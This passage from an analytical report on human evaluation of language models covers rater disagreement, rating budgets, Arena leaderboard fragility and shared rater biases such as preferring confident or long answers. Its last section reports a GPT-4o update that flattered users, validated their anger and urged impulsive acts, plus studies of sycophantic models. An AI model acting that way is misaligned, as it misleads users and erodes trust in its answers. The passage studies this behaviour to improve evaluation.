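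Repetition also can't show whether a lasting disagreement is legitimate, since a rater can be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters could be consistent while answering different questions.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

A single rater may also find several ratings of the same item reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If the form allows only one choice, the rater has to pick one of those ratings, and people and model judges may do so in different ways. This matters because developers usually check a model judge by comparing its choices with those of human raters.

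Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think that only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think that only "no" is, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 all choose "no", the recorded vote is 30 "yes" and 70 "no". Two model judges then rate the same comment 100 times each. The first has the same mix of views as the people but picks "yes" when it finds both ratings reasonable, so it records 70 "yes" and 30 "no". The second finds only "yes" reasonable in 30 runs and only "no" reasonable in the other 70. Its recorded votes match the human ones, so a standard check would select it over the first.

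That would be the wrong choice for a website that wants to hide any comment at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Seventy of the 100 people could reasonably call this one toxic, so the site should hide it. The first judge finds "yes" reasonable in 70 runs and would hide the comment, while the second does so in only 30 and would leave it up.

Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters tick every rating they find reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. They compared the two approaches on 11 real rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as judges. In the worst case, the judges that looked best on forced choices performed 31% worse than those selected with the fuller ratings.

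An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows that which model judges best can depend on answers raters had no way to give. It uses a collection of online comments in which one rating category combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". If up to 20% of the raters who chose that category would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges at deciding which comments to filter. If 30% would have, Mistral Small was best, and its decisions matched the raters' on 84% of comments, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The true percentage is unknown because nobody asked the raters.

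Guerdan and colleagues also prove that, even if no rater makes a mistake, an evaluator can recover the raters' full views from forced choices only if the options cover every combination of ratings that someone might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "both are reasonable" option is enough. Without it, two people with identical views can choose different answers, and an analyst will count this as disagreement.

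### Disagreement as error

Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label. On this view, disagreement shows that some raters are unreliable or that their instructions were inadequate.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual annotation procedure. Several raters label the same documents in a pilot, and the organisers measure their agreement and rewrite the guidelines wherever raters interpreted them differently. Raters who join later practise on documents with known labels. If agreement is still too low, the organisers retrain the raters or, preferably, improve the guidelines again. Many projects also settle the remaining disputes by adjudication, either by a senior rater or through discussion.

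Statistical methods can apply the same idea after the ratings are collected. Xu and Jurgens trace many of these methods to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. It assumes that each item has one hidden correct label and that each rater has characteristic error rates, such as calling a harmful answer safe 20% of the time. An algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the ratings and estimating the error rates from the labels, until neither changes much. It gives less weight to raters who often contradict the estimated labels, and it will treat them as unreliable even if they disagree because they hold a minority view.

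Raters can agree much more when their instructions are clearer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a text-classification task in which three people used revised instructions with clearer definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had already classified the same texts under the old instructions, so practice may explain some of the gain. *DETECT* (2025), which covers simplified German texts, reports an agreement score of 0.75 with refined criteria, against 0.32 in an earlier study with the original ones. However, the datasets differ in size and the two scores aren't directly comparable.

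The first of these results suggests that vague wording can account for more than half of the shortfall from perfect agreement between raters. Evaluators should therefore rule out bad instructions before treating a low kappa as evidence of deep differences in values.

Higher agreement is not always an improvement, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests a method that clarifies the instructions given to model judges. On a set of summaries, agreement between the judges rose by about 0.07, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The same could happen with people. An instruction to prefer the shorter of two correct answers would settle most disputes about length, but the votes would then mainly reflect the taste of whoever wrote the instruction.

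### Disagreement as information

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep raters' differing judgements instead of merging them into one label. Xu and Jurgens credit Cabitza and colleagues with formalising it for language research in 2023, though parts of the idea are older. Perspectivists point out that some disagreement remains even when data is collected carefully. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a well-known result by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, which looks like a matter of logic. Raters continued to disagree as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain the disagreement.

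Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, accept that some disagreement in preference data is error, caused by sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce it. They attribute the rest to real ambiguity and differences in what people value, and argue that researchers neither can nor should eliminate it. Some earlier work kept disagreement because it made models more accurate. Xu and colleagues want to keep it even when it doesn't, as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck"), because a system that serves many people should reflect their different values.

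They want dataset builders to publish each rater's verdict, record who the raters are, and recruit a pool that resembles the people the model will serve. They respond to the objection that a chatbot must eventually give one answer by comparing evaluators to courts. A court's majority ruling is binding, but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions. An evaluator could similarly declare a winner and report how the raters split.

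Keeping rater disagreement in a dataset has critics, including some researchers sympathetic to the idea. Xu and Jurgens warn that disagreement can mix differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue, so a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the mistakes. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) makes a similar point about misinterpretation and describes a partial remedy, asking raters to explain their labels. An explanation such as "I chose the one without the wrong date" is much easier to assess than a vote alone. However, explanations cost money, as do repeated judgements and larger panels.

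A harder problem for perspectivism is deciding whose perspectives to keep. Xu and Jurgens describe this as a question of values that no modelling technique can settle. Group labels don't settle it either, because raters' backgrounds predict only some of their disagreements and people within a group can differ widely.

Perspectivists agree that a misclick is an error, and a sensible defender of the traditional view could accept that no guideline will make everyone like the same poem. The two sides differ mainly over what to assume when the cause of a disagreement between raters is unknown, and the better assumption probably depends on the kind of question.

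### Four disputes

Suppose a user asks a factual question, such as when Condorcet published his jury theorem. One answer gives the correct year, 1785, in a single line, while the other gives 1795 in an elegant paragraph, and 30 of 100 raters choose the second. If the target is correctness, those 30 are wrong, even if they would choose it again. The traditional view works well here, because telling raters to check the date would remove most of the disagreement without losing anything of value. Perspectivists have little reason to object, since the question is not ambiguous. The individual votes are still useful as a warning that many readers will miss the mistake.

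Raters may disagree because the request is ambiguous. The person who wrote the PostgreSQL prompt presumably had one reading in mind. On Arena, that person also casts the vote, so what counts as a good answer is fairly clear. Hired raters have to guess, and better instructions can't tell them what the user meant. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. An evaluator can fix vagueness by defining the concept, but resolving ambiguity in a user's prompt requires more context from the user. Without that context, raters should be able to accept both answers, and the split is worth keeping because it shows that the model might have done better to ask what the user wanted.

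One MultiPref user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Guidelines can require the poem to contain a usable recipe, and a rater who overlooked a missing ingredient has made a mistake. The traditional view, which treats disagreement as error, applies to little else in raters' judgements of the poem. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which people compared pairs of stories by closely matched AI models. One reader preferred the stories from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, 70–80% of the time on most criteria. Another chose them 37% of the time overall. The study treats this as a difference in taste, which seems right for stories of such similar quality, though it calls the pattern only suggestive.

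Another MultiPref user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer objected and the other offered suggestions. Raters may disagree here because they hold different moral views, and expertise doesn't necessarily help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who judged the safety of AI responses about mental health disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. A developer could probably raise agreement a good deal by writing a policy and training raters to apply it. But the developer would then be answering the moral question in advance, and the raters' votes would no longer be evidence about what people think.

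Even on moral questions, some ratings are hard to defend as a difference in perspective. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. At least one of those scores misrepresents the rater's values, whatever they are.

### Which disagreements count as bias

Whether the preferences behind a split vote count as bias depends on what the ratings are meant to measure, as with the fondness for neat layout. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the long answer about necklaces, and the ratings are meant to measure what all users prefer. If 70% of users would also choose the long answer, the pool is unbiased, even though 30 raters disagree with the rest. If only half of users would choose it, the pool overstates support for the long answer by 20 percentage points.

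Random switching is an error almost regardless of what the evaluator wants to measure, but it is noise rather than bias unless it tends to go in one direction. When raters interpret "helpful" differently, the evaluator has to decide which meaning counts before classing any of their votes as biased.

If the evaluator asks only which answer is "better" and has no further target in mind, the votes have nothing to deviate from, so the first premise fails and a larger pool can't fix it. A thousand more votes on the pet question would show more precisely how people are split, but the developer would still have to decide whether the model should answer.

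## How many raters an evaluation needs

The argument for wider pools also assumes that there are enough raters. How many are enough depends partly on what the evaluator calculates from the ratings. Some problems remain even after millions of votes.

### Spreading a budget over items and raters

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 ratings. It could collect one rating for each of 1,000 items, or have 50 people all rate the same 20 items. With N items and K raters per item, the total is N × K ratings, so on a fixed budget, more of one means fewer of the other. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand diners can try one meal each, which gives a good idea of the whole menu, or 20 diners can all try the same 50 meals, which shows how much people differ over each dish.

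Evaluators usually collect between one and five ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, used a simulation to test whether that is enough. They took real datasets in which several people had labelled each item, and fitted a statistical model to each dataset to generate any number of new items and raters. Every simulated item has its own split of opinion, so 70% of people might call one comment toxic, for example.

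Two simulated models labelled the same items as the simulated human raters. Model A's answers followed the human split exactly, so if 70% of raters call a comment toxic, it did so 70% of the time. Model B was slightly worse, and in the main results its answers followed a mixture of 70% human split and 30% random noise. The researchers scored both models against the simulated human ratings, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results with runs that shuffled the two models' answers together. They counted a budget as large enough if the p-value, roughly the chance of seeing such a difference between equally good models, was at most 0.05.

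They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the human majority. Total variation compares the full split of human answers with the model's. If people split 70–30 and the model splits 64–36, the distance is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. The table gives the smallest tested budget that was enough to detect the difference between A and B, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

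| Ratings of | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

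A budget of 1,000 ratings was therefore enough on every dataset for at least one measure, and the designs that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. But the number of ratings needed varies widely between datasets. In the 2024 version of that paper, which looked for a smaller difference between the models, the smallest sufficient budget for one measure was 200 ratings on one hate-speech dataset, with one rater per item, and 10,000 on another, with 100 raters per item.

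### Why the best number depends on the measure

When each comment has many raters, accuracy can fail to distinguish between models that differ. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, model A calls it toxic 70% of the time, and model B does so 64% of the time. With 101 responses from people and from each model, all three majorities will almost always be "toxic", so both models are scored as correct. With a single response from each, model A matches the human rating 58% of the time and model B 55.6%. That difference is too small to detect on one comment but can be detected over thousands, so the budget is better spent on more comments than on more raters per comment.

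Measuring total variation requires many raters because one rating can't reveal a split. A comment with a single "toxic" label looks the same whether everyone agrees with the label or only 55% do. Four raters are still too few to help much. If people divide 80–20 over which of two answers is better, four raters will be unanimous about 41% of the time, while twenty will be unanimous only about 1% of the time. In datasets such as MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, many of the pairs that look settled may therefore not be.

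The best number of raters also depends on the number of options. In simulations with one category more common than the rest, the number that gave the best accuracy rose from 1 with two categories to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. A few votes spread over twelve categories often don't produce a clear winner. Preference forms usually have two to five options, which suggests that an evaluator who only wants to know which model wins more often should spend most of the budget on new prompts.

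The advice to use more than ten raters calls for some caution. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments. Eight comments are enough in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model might be worse only at legal questions or only in Polish, and eight items could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of error or check their results on newly collected data.

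The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. For total variation, p-values were usually lowest with many raters, but confidence intervals tended to be narrowest with one to ten. In one set of runs on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings, the better model scored better on total variation in 86% of trials with one rater per comment, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. On accuracy, it scored better in 86% of trials with one rater per comment and 65% with ten.

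### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person. In practice a paid rater usually judges dozens of items and brings the same habits to each. Suppose five raters compare two models on the same 20 prompts, which gives 100 judgements, and raters' taste for model A's style varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If 100 different people had made the judgements, taste would add a typical error of 0.8/√100, or 0.08 points, to the average. With only five people, the error is 0.8/√5, or about 0.36 points. An analyst who ignores the repeated raters will underestimate the error from taste by a factor of more than four.

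Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a follow-up from May 2026, measured how much this matters. Instead of generating ratings from a fitted model, they resampled real ones, which means drawing repeatedly from the existing data to imitate new studies. They did this in three ways:

- **Following raters across all items.** In DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. The computer draws conversations and people at random, and each person keeps their own ratings of every conversation drawn.
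- **Drawing new raters for each item.** The computer draws items, then draws raters separately for each one from the people who rated it. It takes no account of whether the same person also rated other items.
- **Following raters within batches.** In the toxicity data, the same people rated a batch of 20 comments. The computer draws batches, then draws comments and raters within each batch, and the raters stay the same for the whole batch.

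On the toxicity data, detecting the worse model by accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis drew new raters for each comment, but 2,500 when it tracked raters within batches. For two measures of the spread of opinion, tracking raters raised the number needed from 500 to 1,000. On DICES, the smallest sufficient budget for accuracy stayed at 5,000 ratings, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. Tracking raters made a larger difference when the models were more similar, with 20% of model B's answers altered at random instead of 30%. Accuracy on DICES then required 25,000 ratings when the analysis ignored repeated raters, and even 50,000 were not enough when it tracked them.

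The follow-up recommends that dataset builders consider more raters per item. But for accuracy on the toxicity data, having one rater per comment and using extra ratings to cover more comments was still best. With 20 comments to a batch, 2,500 ratings would come from about 125 raters, whereas the 500 ratings in the other scheme came from 500 separate draws. The number of different people therefore seems to matter more than the number of ratings, which is roughly consistent with the formula for the effective number of raters.

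Neither study by Pandita and colleagues fully covers comparisons between chatbots. Their data mostly concern safety and offensiveness, and the simulated models label items that people have also labelled. No rater chose between two answers to a request for a recipe or a condolence letter. The reasons for tracking raters apply to such choices too, but the number of ratings needed may be quite different. Resampling also can't add opinions that the original pool lacked. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results began to look like those from the toxicity data, so some of the difference between the two datasets may come from the size of their rater pools.

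### Large totals and close races

Unlike a small paid panel, Arena collects most of its votes on new prompts, often from new people. This works well for estimating how often one model beats another, but even a very large number of votes can leave the order of the top models uncertain.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores to confirm the change. In an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places.

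In both of the removed votes, a leading model had lost to a much weaker one. Upsets like these affect Bradley–Terry scores more than expected results do, because a vote's effect on the fit depends on how far the result was from the prediction. If the model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss has nine times the effect of a win (0.9 against 0.1). One of the users had asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred a list that had little to do with C++. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it judged that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 answer in both cases.

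Two votes could decide the order only because the two models were almost tied. One voter changing their mind can overturn an election won by one vote, whether 500 people voted or 5 million. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the second-placed model from the data. Changing the leader then took 38 votes, or 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place.

The same check on 109,892 NBA games needed only 17 removals, so this fragility is not unique to crowds of chatbot users. MT-bench, where mostly graduate students judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust, requiring the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and better questions explain this, though MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have differed more in quality.

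Huang and colleagues changed the top-ranked model in the Arena data by removing two of 57,477 votes, but removing the votes that most affect the ranking is a severe test. When they removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 runs. In the other datasets, it stayed the same in every run. They also ranked the models by their confidence intervals, so that models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Changing which models ranked first then required removing 29 votes instead of two. The two-vote result is good evidence that the top two models were effectively tied, but it doesn't show that the remaining votes were uninformative.

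Small gaps between models are normal on these leaderboards. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time in March 2026, and that most pairs of models had between tens and hundreds of votes. A lead of 7 points, like the one at the top of the text leaderboard in November, gives an expected win rate of about 51%, and it takes roughly 9,500 direct votes before a 95% interval around 51% excludes 50%. For the 34 points between first and fifteenth place, about 400 are enough. Arena can manage with fewer direct votes because results against other opponents also count, but halving the gap still quadruples the number required.

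*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly found, using about 140,000 Arena votes, that most models had wide intervals and many apparent differences in rank were not statistically meaningful.

### Careless votes

Some voters on a free website will pick an answer without reading either one. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) took a public set of Arena votes, assumed it was accurate, and replaced some votes with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of their three test models rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless.

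More votes should largely fix this problem. A random vote is equally likely to go to either model, so random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. With 10% random votes, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50%). The gaps between models shrink, but their order should mostly stay the same if there are enough votes. The three models in this test moved in the ranking because they had few votes. Together they appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, and they were in the middle or lower part of a table of 64, where many models have similar scores.

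Collecting more votes would not correct a bias towards one side if the share of biased votes stayed the same. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, as a dishonest developer might, that model rose 4 to 9 places. Careless voters would cause a similar problem if they tended to pick whichever answer looked longer instead of choosing at random.

### Choosing which model to submit

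A leaderboard can also mislead when developers choose which models' scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena leading up to the Llama 4 release. At the time, a developer could test many variants and publish only the best score.

Picking the highest-scoring of several variants inflates the score even if the variants are identical. Each variant's score is its true strength plus some luck from a limited number of votes, and the highest score probably belongs to one that was lucky. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two identical variants will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points. Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two copies of the same model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.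 Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism, pointing out that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It also argued that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

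The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for its simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the size of these gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In its own simulation of identical models, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point, since scores based on 3,000 votes vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

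This kind of luck also has less effect on a score as new votes arrive. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 14 points too high and it then receives 27,000 new votes, the combined score is only about 1.4 points too high. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under the policy Arena published in April 2026, the score of any model it tested privately before release is preliminary until "enough" new votes come in.

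Even without private testing, developers can exploit luck by releasing several nearly identical models and letting them all compete. Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so an extra copy no longer gives the developer another chance at a lucky high score. They prove that, under this rule, the most a developer can gain by submitting copies shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair.

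If a developer picks a variant that voters really do like better, new votes will not remove its advantage. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note giving Arena's side of the dispute, distinguishes this advantage from luck and says it is not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair defence if the goal is to measure what Arena's voters prefer. But if the 27 variants differ mainly in length, formatting or friendliness, the developer may be selecting the one that best suits the voters' habits, and new votes from the same crowd would confirm its lead, however many there were.

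## Biases that most raters share

A developer gains much from submitting the variant that suits voters' habits only when many voters share those habits, because differing tastes would mostly cancel out. The third premise of the case for wider pools is that raters' errors are not mostly shared. Agreement between raters can't confirm this, so researchers have to compare raters with an outside standard, or change one thing about an answer or its presentation and measure how far the ratings move. An effect on the average rating counts as shared bias even if some raters are unaffected.

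### Confident tone

People may take confidence as a sign that a writer is right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with five language models, which answered how-to questions, summarised news articles and wrote product descriptions. They instructed the models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers, who saw the prompts and answers but not these instructions, marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. For factual errors, they were asked to check claims with Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error.

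| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out refusals. The crowdworkers found the authoritative answers the most accurate of the three, while the researchers found them the least accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Vocabulary mattered much less than tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of answers written under other hidden instructions to use simple language, and in 4.4% of those written under instructions to use complex language.

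The researchers' own marks are an imperfect standard, because they designed the experiment and describe their ratings as not strictly unbiased. The 300 answers also cover five kinds of instruction, with about 60 answers each, so a rate of 24.6% could easily be off by 11 points either way. It is therefore unclear whether the authoritative instruction made the models less accurate. But chance can't explain why crowdworkers found errors in so few authoritative answers. The researchers may have been stricter in general, but that wouldn't obviously explain why they differed from the crowd by 5 points on cautious answers and 22 on authoritative ones.

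The models date from 2023, so the effect may differ in size with current ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines a related question: how much people rely on a model that sounds confident, rather than whether they notice its errors.

Adding crowdworkers and taking a majority vote could make this problem worse. Suppose each one notices a false claim in a confident answer 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three would then notice it 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 8%. A larger group helps if one person's objection is enough to trigger a check, although someone would still have to deal with the false alarms. Under that rule, three people would catch the claim 66% of the time and eleven would catch it 98% of the time.

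Asking raters about errors separately from overall quality has limited benefit, because their general impression of an answer seems to affect how they mark specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suggest that using trained raters with incentives to be careful might partly fix this.

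### Length and formatting

Raters usually prefer longer answers. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown, which asks people to compare two replies during their ordinary chats. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures don't add up to 100% because users can also call both answers good or both bad.

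These win rates alone don't show that users overrate length, because stronger models might simply write more. Style control tries to separate the two by adding length to the Bradley–Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the version that Arena introduced:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g × d)))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, d is the relative difference in length between their answers, and g is the effect of that difference on voters. Arena estimates g and the strengths together from the votes. To get d, it divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, d is about 0.02, but for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is about 0.33.

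If one model writes 600 tokens and an equally strong rival writes 200, d is 0.5. With a fitted g of 0.6, length adds 0.3 to the exponent, and the wordier model wins 57% of the votes. Without style control, it would appear to lead by about 52 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026. With style control, those extra wins are counted as an effect of length, and both models get the same strength.

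A statistical fit can separate the effect of length from quality only because each model's answers vary in length. A wordy model sometimes writes the shorter answer, and if it wins less often in those comparisons than it usually does against the same opponent, the fit attributes the difference to length. If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, it would be very hard to tell from the votes whether a wordy model was winning through quality or wordiness.

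Arena's version also counts headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Scale AI found similar shifts in 2025. Its style control adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Models can share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap.

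| Model | Rank without style control | Controlling for length only | Controlling for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Some of the formatting effect comes from the display rather than the model. The chat app turns Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, into a neat layout. OpenAI's o3 often left the notation out, and Scale AI chose not to ask for it. Controlling only for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

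Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more thought, though it acknowledges that a factor it left out of its analysis could explain the pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning fell from joint second to seventh when Scale AI controlled only for loading time. This adjustment may unfairly penalise a model whose extra reasoning time improved its answer.

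The same objection applies to length. A solution that shows its working is longer than a bare result, and often better. Li and colleagues give this example and note that their analysis is observational. If a model tends to write longer answers in the battles where it also explains more, g will include the value of the explanation, and style control will remove credit that the model deserves. The fairest score probably lies between the plain and adjusted scores, but we can't tell where from the votes.

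An experiment could help test whether length itself affects raters' preferences by randomly telling the same model to answer briefly or at length, much as Hosking and colleagues varied tone. The longer version would usually contain more information, so researchers would also need to measure how much readers learned from each. Li and colleagues said they planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

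Style control also corrects only for the features it includes. In a later analysis, Arena added the number of emojis and each answer's tone, as classified by a language model. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. When Arena controlled for these features as well, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

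Extra votes make the estimate of g more precise, but they can't show whether voters like long answers for a good reason.

### Agreement and flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

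In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to its training reward signals. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

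The same preference helped the update pass its checks. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. Testing the update on more users would probably have made the mistake easier to make, because it would have measured more precisely how much they liked it.

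OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Experiments support the idea that people rate sycophantic answers too highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

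Sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale in the live chats, and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Participants still trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, both in the live chats and in one of the imagined disputes. This preference is a clear bias if ratings are meant to identify advice that serves the user well.

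A more varied pool might do little to correct this preference for flattery. The effects persisted after Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI, although they didn't test people outside the United States. Using raters with no stake in the conversation seems more promising, since the Reddit readers were outsiders and had judged the same behaviour to be wrong. But outsiders know less about what the user needed, and people who only imagined being in the dispute still preferred the flattering reply.

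Asking raters a different question might also help. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. Raters can apparently enjoy an answer without thinking it more useful, so asking only which answer they prefer may hide a distinction they can make.

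Some evidence suggests that raters penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The model ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instruction, and 8.7% when told to be highly sycophantic. Without this pressure, all versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

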